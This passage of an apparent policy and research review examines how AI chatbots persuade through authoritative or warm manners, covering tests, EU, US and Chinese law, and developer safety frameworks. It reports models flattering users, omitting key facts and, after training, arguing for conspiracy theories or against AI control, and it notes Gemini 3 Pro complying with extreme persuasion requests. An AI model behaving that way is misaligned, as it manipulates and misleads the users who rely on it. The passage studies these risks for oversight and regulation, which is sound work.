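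| Type of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial views | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

Adjusting the model's internal activity towards traits such as sycophancy, without retraining it, had little consistent effect. The training result suggests that training a shopping assistant to sell headphones could also make it more willing to argue for conspiracy theories. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to answer any claim with a one-sided case, because its training examples had that format. Which explanation is right would matter little to a user. The experiment covered only one small model and one set of arguments, and no human raters checked the AI evaluator's decisions in this version of the test.

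Poungpeth (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited five models on everyday advice and found persuasive strategies in virtually all conversations. The models relied heavily on logic and numbers, with more emotional strategies in conversations about mental health. The audit is useful evidence that models adopt an authoritative manner without being asked, but it is too broad as a measure of harm because a good adviser would also appeal to logic and evidence.

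A model may use a technique often without affecting people's opinions. In the voice conversations described in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), sycophancy was nearly universal and affected how people experienced the conversation, but it did not influence how their opinions changed. However, there were few conversations without sycophancy for comparison, so an effect on opinions would be hard to detect.

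### Deliberative polls as a standard

Neither propensity nor efficacy shows whether a change of mind was a good one. If a user learns about the fund's fee and decides against it for that good reason, an efficacy score would count the change the same way as a successful swindle. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing a model's influence with that of a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers survey the participants' opinions before and after.

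This approach is attractive because people only have to agree on whether the process is fair, not on which opinions are right. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls and had 4,088 people in the US each talk with one of six models. Most discussed the proposals, while a control group discussed travel. The researchers didn't tell either the models or the participants to persuade anyone, so these conversations are closer to ordinary use than those in most persuasion experiments.

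On average, the conversations moved opinions in similar directions to the polls, whereas the chats about travel did not. But unlike the polls, the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after people talked to a model, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause but did not test it.

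An average can hide a chatbot's influence when the chatbot pushes people's opinions in opposite directions. Suppose one person rates a proposal 3 out of 10 and another rates it 7, and a flattering chatbot moves them to 2 and 8. The average is still 5, so the chatbot seems to have had no effect. Researchers who measure influence by changes in opinion need to look at the spread of opinions as well as the average.

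Matching the results of deliberative polls also doesn't show that a model persuades people by the same means. A chatbot could use jargon and praise to lead people to the conclusion they would have reached through careful discussion. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against training models to match the polls. They also note that a model might do better than a poll, that old polls go out of date, and that somebody has to choose the experts' material. A more basic difficulty in the case of the saver with $20,000 is that nobody holds deliberative polls on personal investments.

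People in the study found some models much more enjoyable, accurate and compelling than others, rating DeepSeek V3.1 well and GPT-5 poorly, yet the models had very similar effects on opinions. Being liked may therefore matter less than it seems when a model has no side to argue. The models also differed in other ways, so confirming this would require an experiment that varied only manner.

### What a test of manner would need

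The table compares the main tests. Its last two columns show whether each one scores features of an authoritative or attractive manner.

| Test | What the model is told | Who is on the other side | Authoritative manner | Attractive manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | To pursue a hidden goal, with or without manipulation | People | Only through participants' ratings | Only through participants' ratings |
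| Attempt to Persuade Eval | To persuade | Simulated user | No | No |
| PersuSafety | To persuade, with a list of tactics | Simulated user | False expertise, overwhelming information | Love-bombing |
| CogManip | To pursue a hidden goal | Simulated user | False authority | Flattery, agreement |
| DarkBench | Nothing beyond the prompt | Nobody | No | Sycophancy, friendship, seeming human |
| DeliberationBench | To discuss a topic | People | Only through participants' ratings | Only through participants' ratings |

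None of these tests scores both authoritative and attractive manner in conversations between real people and a model with no goal of its own. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) argues more broadly that most benchmarks for manipulation and persuasion have no connection to what people do afterwards.

A better test would start with ordinary instructions. In Akbulut's simulated conversations, the eight cues appeared in just 1.9% of responses when the model's task was only to help the user decide. The most useful addition to this research would be the equivalent rate for false authority, unjustified confidence, flattery and one-sided omissions.

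Invented credentials, unjustified confidence and omissions each need their own definition. A judge can recognise an invented credential in a single response, but detecting unjustified confidence requires many answers whose accuracy is known. To find omissions, experts would have to list the essential facts for each question in advance. For the fund, the list would include the fee and the bad year. The judge could then check each answer against the list without deciding which facts matter.

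Finding a persuasive bias requires comparing users. Researchers could send the same question about the fund in an eager tone and a reluctant one, keeping the user's finances and stated tolerance for losses the same. These invented figures show how many times in 100 each chatbot recommends the fund.

| Invented example | Eager tone | Reluctant tone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that ignores tone | 40 | 40 |
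| Chatbot tilted towards agreement | 80 | 10 |
| Chatbot tilted towards the fund | 90 | 88 |

The gap between the columns shows a tilt towards agreement. A tilt towards the fund doesn't produce one, so researchers would need a benchmark to detect it, such as how often independent advisers recommend the fund to people with the same finances.

Only experiments on people can show whether a chatbot's manner changes their decisions. The experiment outlined earlier, which varies evidence and expert manner independently, would also need a warm version and a balanced control group. This would be expensive because, by a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of people who buy the fund would take about 1,500 people for each version of the chatbot. Automated tests could reduce the cost by identifying which features are common enough in ordinary answers to be worth testing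 on people.

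## What laws and regulators require

Several of the main rules in the EU, the United States and China partly cover persuasion through an authoritative or attractive manner, though none mentions it. Some apply to particular techniques, and others to particular harms, missing disclosures or types of product.

| Rule | What it mainly targets | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive technique, but only with significant harm | February 2025 |
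| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only with significant harm | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most advanced models | A model's capacity for large-scale manipulation | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure that the user is dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Misleading claims and omissions; practices that cause substantial injury | 1938 |
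| California's SB 243 | Product type: companion chatbots | January 2026 |
| China's measures on human-like services | Product type: services for continuous emotional interaction | July 2026 |

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and Article 5 lists the practices it bans outright. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions:

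- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

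The ban applies only if all four conditions hold and there is a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission wants national authorities to read the law.

Any chatbot available in Europe meets the first condition. For the second, the Commission describes three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example by showing an image in a video too briefly for viewers to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

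The European Commission interprets the EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques to include systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. The Future of Privacy Forum reaches the same conclusion in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban could therefore cover an ordinary assistant that nobody told to sell anything. A model may learn to manipulate from examples in its training text, or because manipulative answers earn rewards during reinforcement learning from human feedback.

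The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions. It doesn't explain how to tell incidental manipulation from learned behaviour, and a bias that arises as a by-product of training could be either. Frequency would be a reasonable test. If a chatbot leaves out a fund's fee in three of 100 conversations about the fund, the omission looks incidental, but if it does so in 90, the behaviour is probably learned.

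The false answer about the fund is clearly misleading, but it may be the easiest of the three to excuse. The Commission accepts that generative AI sometimes makes things up and suggests that incidental hallucinations may not count as deceptive techniques, particularly when the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts such as health, education and elections. The Commission's examples don't include finance, but the list is only illustrative.

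The expert answer could count as deceptive because of the facts it leaves out. The Commission draws on EU consumer law to interpret the ban, and under that law accurate information can still be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The warm answer leaves out the same facts, so it could also count as deceptive, though its praise alone would probably not be a prohibited technique. The guidelines' closest example to an attractive manner is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it.

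### Would the saver have decided differently?

The third condition concerns informed decisions, which the European Commission says require knowledge of the available options and the risks and benefits of each. A saver who has not heard about the fee or the bad year lacks some of that knowledge. Authorities only have to prove that the answer was likely to impair the decision of an average person in the group the system affects, not that it changed anyone's behaviour.

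The "average person" also comes from consumer law, where it means someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A company could argue that such a person would look up the fee before moving $20,000. But the Commission cites the 2024 *Compass Banca* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. The guidelines also let authorities consider a specific individual when manipulation is highly personalised.

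The warm answer raises a different difficulty, because the ban requires a decision the person would not otherwise have made. If the saver already wanted to buy the fund, a chatbot that agreed may have made them more confident without changing what they did. The ban is therefore better suited to assistants that talk people into things than to those that encourage bad ideas people already had. This gap is significant because agreement most clearly affects people's confidence in what they already think.

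### How much harm is significant?

The AI Act doesn't define significant harm. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and widespread the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the affected people are. Financial harm counts, and so does the cumulative effect of several actions.

If the fund lost a third of its value, the saver would lose about $6,700. That could be serious for someone who needs a deposit for a flat next spring, but much less so for someone who can wait for the fund to recover. The loss would also have to be reasonably likely. If one year in ten is as bad as the one the chatbot left out, the chance of at least one such year in the next three is about 27%. The Commission gives no figure for how likely the loss must be.

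An authority would probably not ban the chatbot over the expert answer alone. The fund is lawful and has usually made money, whereas the European Commission's example of financial harm is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are high. The case for a ban would be stronger if the chatbot had steered thousands of people with short-term needs into the fund.

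The requirement of significant harm also excludes manipulation that benefits people. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. El-Sayed and colleagues would still see a process harm if the chatbot bypassed people's reasoning. Article 5(1)(a) therefore does not cover process harm when no significant outcome harm is likely.

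### Vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, there must be a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that such people may already be less able to make informed decisions or protect themselves.

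The guidelines give the example of a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive abilities by targeting them with deceptive investment schemes. If the saver were 82 and had trouble following the figures, the ban could apply if the chatbot recognised the confusion and responded with simpler reassurances and more pressure. The ban would be harder to apply if the chatbot gave everyone the same expert answer, because it would not be exploiting the saver's age in particular.

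Temporary problems such as unemployment and heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness can't, because anyone may experience it. The European Commission notes that exploiting loneliness could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). The exclusion matters for attractive persuasiveness because a lonely user may be especially responsive to a friendly chatbot without being old, disabled or poor.

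Other EU laws may fit the savings example better. Consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices, whether or not they cause significant harm. If a bank put the chatbot on its website to give investment advice, financial rules would require the bank to disclose costs and check whether the fund suited the customer. It is less clear which rules apply to an independent assistant that recommends another company's fund, because its provider may not be selling the fund or acting as an investment adviser.

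### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks from highly capable models that could affect the EU on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic calculations.

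Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that shows companies one way to meet these duties. The code's safety chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The experts who led the drafting had five to 15 companies in mind, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks under the Code: attacks with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The manipulation must target large populations or important decision-makers, and may use persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition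 emphasises long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

A single saver is not a large population or an important decision-maker. A chatbot that steers millions of savers towards the same fund comes closer to the Code's description, but a bias that is a by-product of training is not obviously "strategic". Elsewhere, the Code lists a model's tendency to manipulate, deceive or obscure its sources as a possible cause of systemic risk. Providers could reasonably disagree about whether to include a persuasive bias in their assessments.

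Before releasing a model, a provider that follows the Code has to work through several steps:

1. Describe scenarios in which the model could cause harmful manipulation.
2. Gather evidence from experts, past incidents and state-of-the-art tests, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Compare the results with risk levels set in advance, leaving a margin for error.
4. Withhold or restrict the model if the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and assess it again.
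5. Send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release and describes how the provider intends the model to behave, including its standing instructions.

Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A provider can skip this if the model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. Providers must also keep monitoring the model after release, report serious incidents and give independent researchers access.

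The third step is hard to apply to persuasion. The Code requires providers to define measurable risk levels in terms of a model's capabilities, and they may also include its propensities. A provider could set a limit on how many points one conversation moves people's opinions, but such effects in the lab were several times larger than the effect of covert persuasion over eight weeks. A capability limit also misses an assistant that is only moderately persuasive but tilts nearly every answer in the same direction.

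Time is another constraint. The European Commission's chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues would take 40 business days, plus 20 for participants to get used to the service. Providers may take longer than 20 days, but those in a hurry to release a model have a reason to prefer short tests, which can't show whether influence builds up.

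One suggested way to monitor a model after release is to collect feedback from users. This would help find threats or obvious errors, but it could easily miss flattery, which users often rate highly.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw the model. *AI Act impune deja transparență firmelor* (Munteanu, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with up to €1.4 billion for a practice banned under Article 5.

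A provider can decline to sign the Code, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties. Enforcement has become a regular subject for the European AI Board, where EU countries coordinate how they apply the Act. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Board's agenda for September 17 included enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents.

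### Disclosure and misplaced trust

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. Daws (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* that these duties took effect in August 2026. In *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza*, Feleppa (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking them at €15 million.

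The Digital Omnibus, a reform the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, caused some confusion about the date because it postponed some of the Act's other duties to 2027 and 2028. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, warned businesses that penalties for high-risk systems were on hold but that Article 50 applied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the law is excessively demanding and that the reform postponed duties without fixing this.

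The delay makes little difference to everyday persuasion, because a general assistant that discusses savings usually isn't a high-risk system. High-risk systems include those that score people for credit or decide whether they qualify for public benefits.

While the AI Act was being drafted, Li (2023) argued in *The Dark Side of ChatGPT* that telling people they are talking to AI would not stop them from trusting it too much. Users also need to know which answers to believe, and an eloquent, apparently knowledgeable chatbot can present made-up claims as confidently as facts. Li's article included an early version of the accuracy paradox.

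Later experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues support Li's main objection. Telling people that agreement came from an AI did little to reduce its influence on them. A saver who asks a chatbot about a fund also already knows they are talking to an AI, so the disclosure required by Article 50 gives them no new information.

The labelling duty is still useful because a label helps someone who would otherwise think that a voice on the phone belongs to a relative. The European Commission sees visible labels as one way to reduce the risk of deception, alongside the ban on the most harmful cases. Labels are also inexpensive to provide and don't require an authority to judge the content of a conversation.

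Li wanted chatbots to remind people to verify answers, and to refuse sensitive medical and legal questions while directing users to authoritative sources. Reminders are easy to add, but even the more pointed warnings in Ibrahim's experiment didn't reliably change people's judgments. Refusal would prevent bad advice but also block much good advice, including for people who can't afford a lawyer. Li also complained that users had no way to contest harmful answers. The final Act partly addresses this by letting anyone with grounds to suspect a violation complain to a national authority.

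### Bias that EU law reaches only indirectly

Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, identify a problem that disclosure doesn't address, which they call communication bias. A model has this bias when it systematically favours certain social, cultural or political perspectives in ways that can affect users' beliefs and public debate. The bias can appear in claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. The concept resembles persuasive bias, but it wouldn't cover a model that favours an investment fund unless that preference reflected a wider social or political perspective.

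They argue that the AI Act deals with this bias only as a by-product of other aims. Its rules on training data, accuracy and human oversight apply mostly to high-risk systems and are strongest before release. After release, the Act relies largely on providers to monitor their own products and report incidents. These rules might catch a system that discriminates against some loan applicants, but they are less suited to catching an assistant that gives slightly more space to one side of a political argument.

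The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, deals mainly with illegal content, advertising and the duties of platforms towards their users. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks to public debate and elections. This duty can cover a model built into a large search engine, but Kuenzler and Schmid point out that lawyers dispute whether a standalone language model fits the Act's definitions.

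The Code of Practice covers the distortion of beliefs and mentions damage to democratic processes, so Kuenzler and Schmid overstate their case when they claim that none of the new frameworks was devised with influence on people's political views in mind. But they are right that a mild, unplanned slant in an ordinary assistant could fall outside the Code, which is about strategic influence by a few very capable models.

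As a remedy, Kuenzler and Schmid propose more competition between models and more say for users in how companies design them. Competition would reduce the risk that one company's slant reaches nearly everyone. It offers less protection against flattery, because users may choose the model that agrees with them, as a small majority did in Ibrahim's companionship research. In *Shaping Minds with Machines*, a shorter account of the argument, they also recommend outside audits and shared tests for bias and sycophancy, which would address flattery more directly.

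The planned Digital Fairness Act could eventually fill some of the remaining gaps. The Commission's 2025 public consultation on it dealt with manipulative interface design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, but Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. As of early December 2026, the planned Act imposes no duties.

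### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, relies mainly on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whatever technology a company uses.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. Under a separate test, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

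The FTC's test for deception fits the expert answer better than Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act does, because it covers omissions and doesn't require significant harm. An investor would normally care about the fee and the bad year. It is harder to decide who is making the claim. If a fund company built the chatbot to attract customers, the FTC could treat the answer as the company's sales pitch. It is less clear that an AI company makes a claim to consumers each time its general assistant gives an opinion about somebody else's fund.

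Praise and agreement are harder to describe as deceptive, so the FTC would probably have to show that they were unfair. Small losses can add up to substantial injury if enough people suffer them. But the company could reply that the saver had the annual report and could easily have avoided the loss by reading it. It would then matter whether a warm manner made people less likely to open the report, which researchers have barely tested.

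In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, develop characters and make money from engagement. The agency noted that chatbots often communicate like a friend or confidant, which may lead young people to trust them. This concern is about attractive persuasiveness. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

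### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, its operator must make clear that it isn't. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

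An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent companions from using unpredictable rewards and other techniques to encourage more use, but legislators removed this provision. The final law therefore regulates a type of product and imposes duties about disclosure and a few serious harms. It does not restrict most of the techniques that make a companion persuasive.

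In the savings example, SB 243 probably wouldn't cover the bank's adviser, because the law excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service. It might cover a general assistant that can sustain a relationship, but even then it wouldn't require the assistant to mention the fund's fee.

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and repeated reminders that the user is not talking to a human. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares American and Chinese rules, describes both states' approach as a procedural defence. This approach leaves adults to decide what kind of artificial relationship they want and intervenes mainly in extreme cases such as self-harm.

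### China's rules on human-like services

China regulates a similar type of product more extensively through its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, identifies the measures as Order No. 21 of the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies, which issued them on April 10, 2026. They took effect on July 15, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms.

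The measures apply to services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to offer the public in China continuous emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, did not include the word "continuous". It covered emotional interaction with people through text, images, sound or video, which, read literally, could have included a customer service chatbot that apologised warmly. The final wording refers more clearly to companion services.

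Earlier Chinese rules concentrated on content, algorithms and data. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* links the change to concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among children and older people. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, go further in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. They interpret the measures as the first to treat inducement through human-like design as the central risk. On that reading, regulators are worried about an attractive manner itself, although the rules address it by regulating a category of product.

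China requires providers to assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launching it. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*, they must do so again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. User numbers are a better indication of how many people a service might influence than the EU's threshold, which depends on the computing power used in training. A small model with a charming persona and two million users would exceed the Chinese threshold but could fall far below the European one.

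The measures also require providers to prevent addiction, and Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they don't comply. A general assistant could still give the saver the expert answer without falling under the measures, because one question about a fund is not continuous emotional interaction. The measures would cover a companion that had comforted the saver every night for months before recommending the fund.

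China's draft differs from the American approach. It treated users of AI companions as vulnerable and expected providers to build social values into their products, instead of leaving the matter to individual choice. This could protect people who don't notice how attached they have become, but it also gives the state more influence over what a companion may say and which relationships it should encourage.

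### Free speech and vague rules

Kuenzler and Schmid worry that broad rules on harmful content could restrict legitimate speech. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Governments have used similar reasons to justify censorship and internet shutdowns. In the EU, the Commission, a political body, oversees the most advanced models. A company that feared a fine might also train its model to avoid controversial subjects, which could introduce a new bias.

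The limits of Article 5 address part of this objection. The ban applies only where there is both a manipulative technique and significant harm, and the European Commission expressly excludes lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, based on relevant and accurate information, and respectful of people's ability to decide. Advertising is not manipulation merely because it tries to influence people. A chatbot could therefore argue passionately for a political party without breaking the ban, as long as it didn't deceive or manipulate people in a seriously harmful way.

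Those limits are vague, however. The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques or significant harm, and the guidelines repeatedly call for a case-by-case assessment. Defenders can point out that EU consumer law has relied for two decades on similarly open terms, whose meaning courts and authorities have gradually worked out. But companies now face fines of up to 7% of turnover while they wait for such decisions. The Commission has responded by interpreting the ban narrowly, which makes it more predictable but misses cases like the expert answer. The proposed duty of truth would cover more answers but leave companies less certain about what they must do.

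In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech limits what legislators can require, but it is unsettled whether that protection covers a chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that the output of Character.AI, a companion service, was speech. The case concerned a teenager who had died by suicide after using the service. American courts are generally more tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain facts than of rules about which opinions it may express, so a law requiring a notice that a chatbot is AI is easier to defend than a law banning flattery.

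董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that China's rules need better definitions of key concepts, don't make the position of the regulated companies clear and classify vulnerable people too crudely. They suggest adding a list of covered services to the general definition, separating the duties of direct and indirect providers, and taking users' mental state into account. The Cyberspace Administration of China had promised in its draft to supervise services according to their type and risk, and to leave room for innovation. That could make the rules less burdensome, but it leaves officials with considerable discretion over speech in a country that already censors it heavily.

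Free-speech objections are weaker when a rule specifies the facts that advice must include. An official can check whether a chatbot disclosed a fund's fee without deciding which political opinions are acceptable. If a rule required balance in a conversation about immigration, someone would have to decide which facts are relevant and which views are reasonable. Deciding what savings advice must include is much less contentious, and regulators already do this when they set out what a human financial adviser must tell a client.

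## What developers have committed to and what works

Few laws cover answers that persuade by sounding expert or warm, so how often people receive them depends mostly on the companies that train the models. These companies set out their commitments in safety frameworks, which set how capable a model may become before the company must add safeguards, and in behaviour specifications, which describe how a model should treat its users. Google's safety framework has a threshold for manipulation that could delay a release, as OpenAI's once did.

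| Company | Persuasion in its safety framework | What it has measured and published |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A threshold for harmful manipulation, marked exploratory | Manipulative cues; changes in people's beliefs and actions |
| OpenAI | Not tracked since April 2025; listed without risk levels in a separate document about legal duties | Sycophancy; political bias |
| Anthropic | No threshold in the 2025 versions | Sycophancy; political even-handedness |
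| xAI | Assessed as a capability that could enable harm | A word game between two models; sycophancy; overconfidence |

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed persuasion among the risks its Preparedness Framework evaluated. It removed the category two months later. The second version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. Under the first version, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" on a tracked risk after safeguards. It had rated some models, including o1, "medium" on persuasion.

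The new framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet its criteria for inclusion, but doesn't explain which ones it fails. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and points to its work on standards and state laws for recording where digital content came from. Such records could help someone recognise a faked video, but they wouldn't help a saver who has asked a chatbot about a fund.

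OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what replaces the category: the company's Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Only the Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour specification, deals with an assistant that nobody is misusing. The February 2025 version prohibits the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and it counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. It also calls for an objective point of view, with attention to each position in proportion to the evidence. A chatbot that regularly left out the fund's fee would break these rules. But the Model Spec describes OpenAI's aims in training, and falling short of them doesn't automatically block a model's release.

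Manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which a single incident can meet by causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It defines three levels of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The new framework doesn't bring back the old limit on releases, because OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

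Monitoring is a reasonable way to catch an influence operation, where hundreds of accounts might request variations on one script. It is much less likely to catch a persuasive bias, because each conversation about the fund looks like a normal request for advice and a normal answer.

### Google's threshold and its test results

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A Google representative told Axios that the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

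Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably result in severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google must then write a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards are adequate, before releasing the model publicly. The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so the threshold is about what a malicious person could do with the model.

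Two features of the framework weaken it as a protection against everyday persuasion. The 2026 version added a lower level for weapons and for loss of control, to catch significant but less than severe harm, but none for manipulation. An assistant that cost many savers a modest sum each could therefore go unnoticed. Google also considers whether other companies' models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds little risk. Since persuasive models are already common, that reasoning could justify releasing another one.

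Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 people that used the same basic design as Akbulut and colleagues' study. Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It also used manipulative cues more often than the older model, even when it was told only to help the user reach a decision. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, based on its effect on people rather than its use of these cues.

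Google reported that the results were not near its "alert threshold", the point at which it would look more closely, but it gave no figure for that threshold, so outsiders can't tell how wide the margin was. Comparing each model with the previous one could also miss a gradual rise. If each of five new models moved people two points further than the one before, a trial that can only detect differences of five points or more would miss every increase, even though the fifth model would be ten points more persuasive than the original. The comparison with flashcards guards against this, provided Google keeps using the same cards.

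Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, covering threat models, an assessment against the threshold and external testing. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has headings for cyberattacks and weapons, but none for manipulation.

A model can be below Google's threshold and still agree to persuade people of terrible things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the group's earlier test on newer models. GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, without any attempt to get round its safeguards. Google had made a version of Gemini 2.5 much less willing to comply after the first round of tests, so an improvement in one model doesn't necessarily carry over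 to the next.

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro seems to contradict this. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. But the two teams used different prompts and counted different things. Kowal's test would count a calm, well-organised case for joining an extremist group, while an automated check for overt harm might pass it.

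### Anthropic, xAI and companies that publish little

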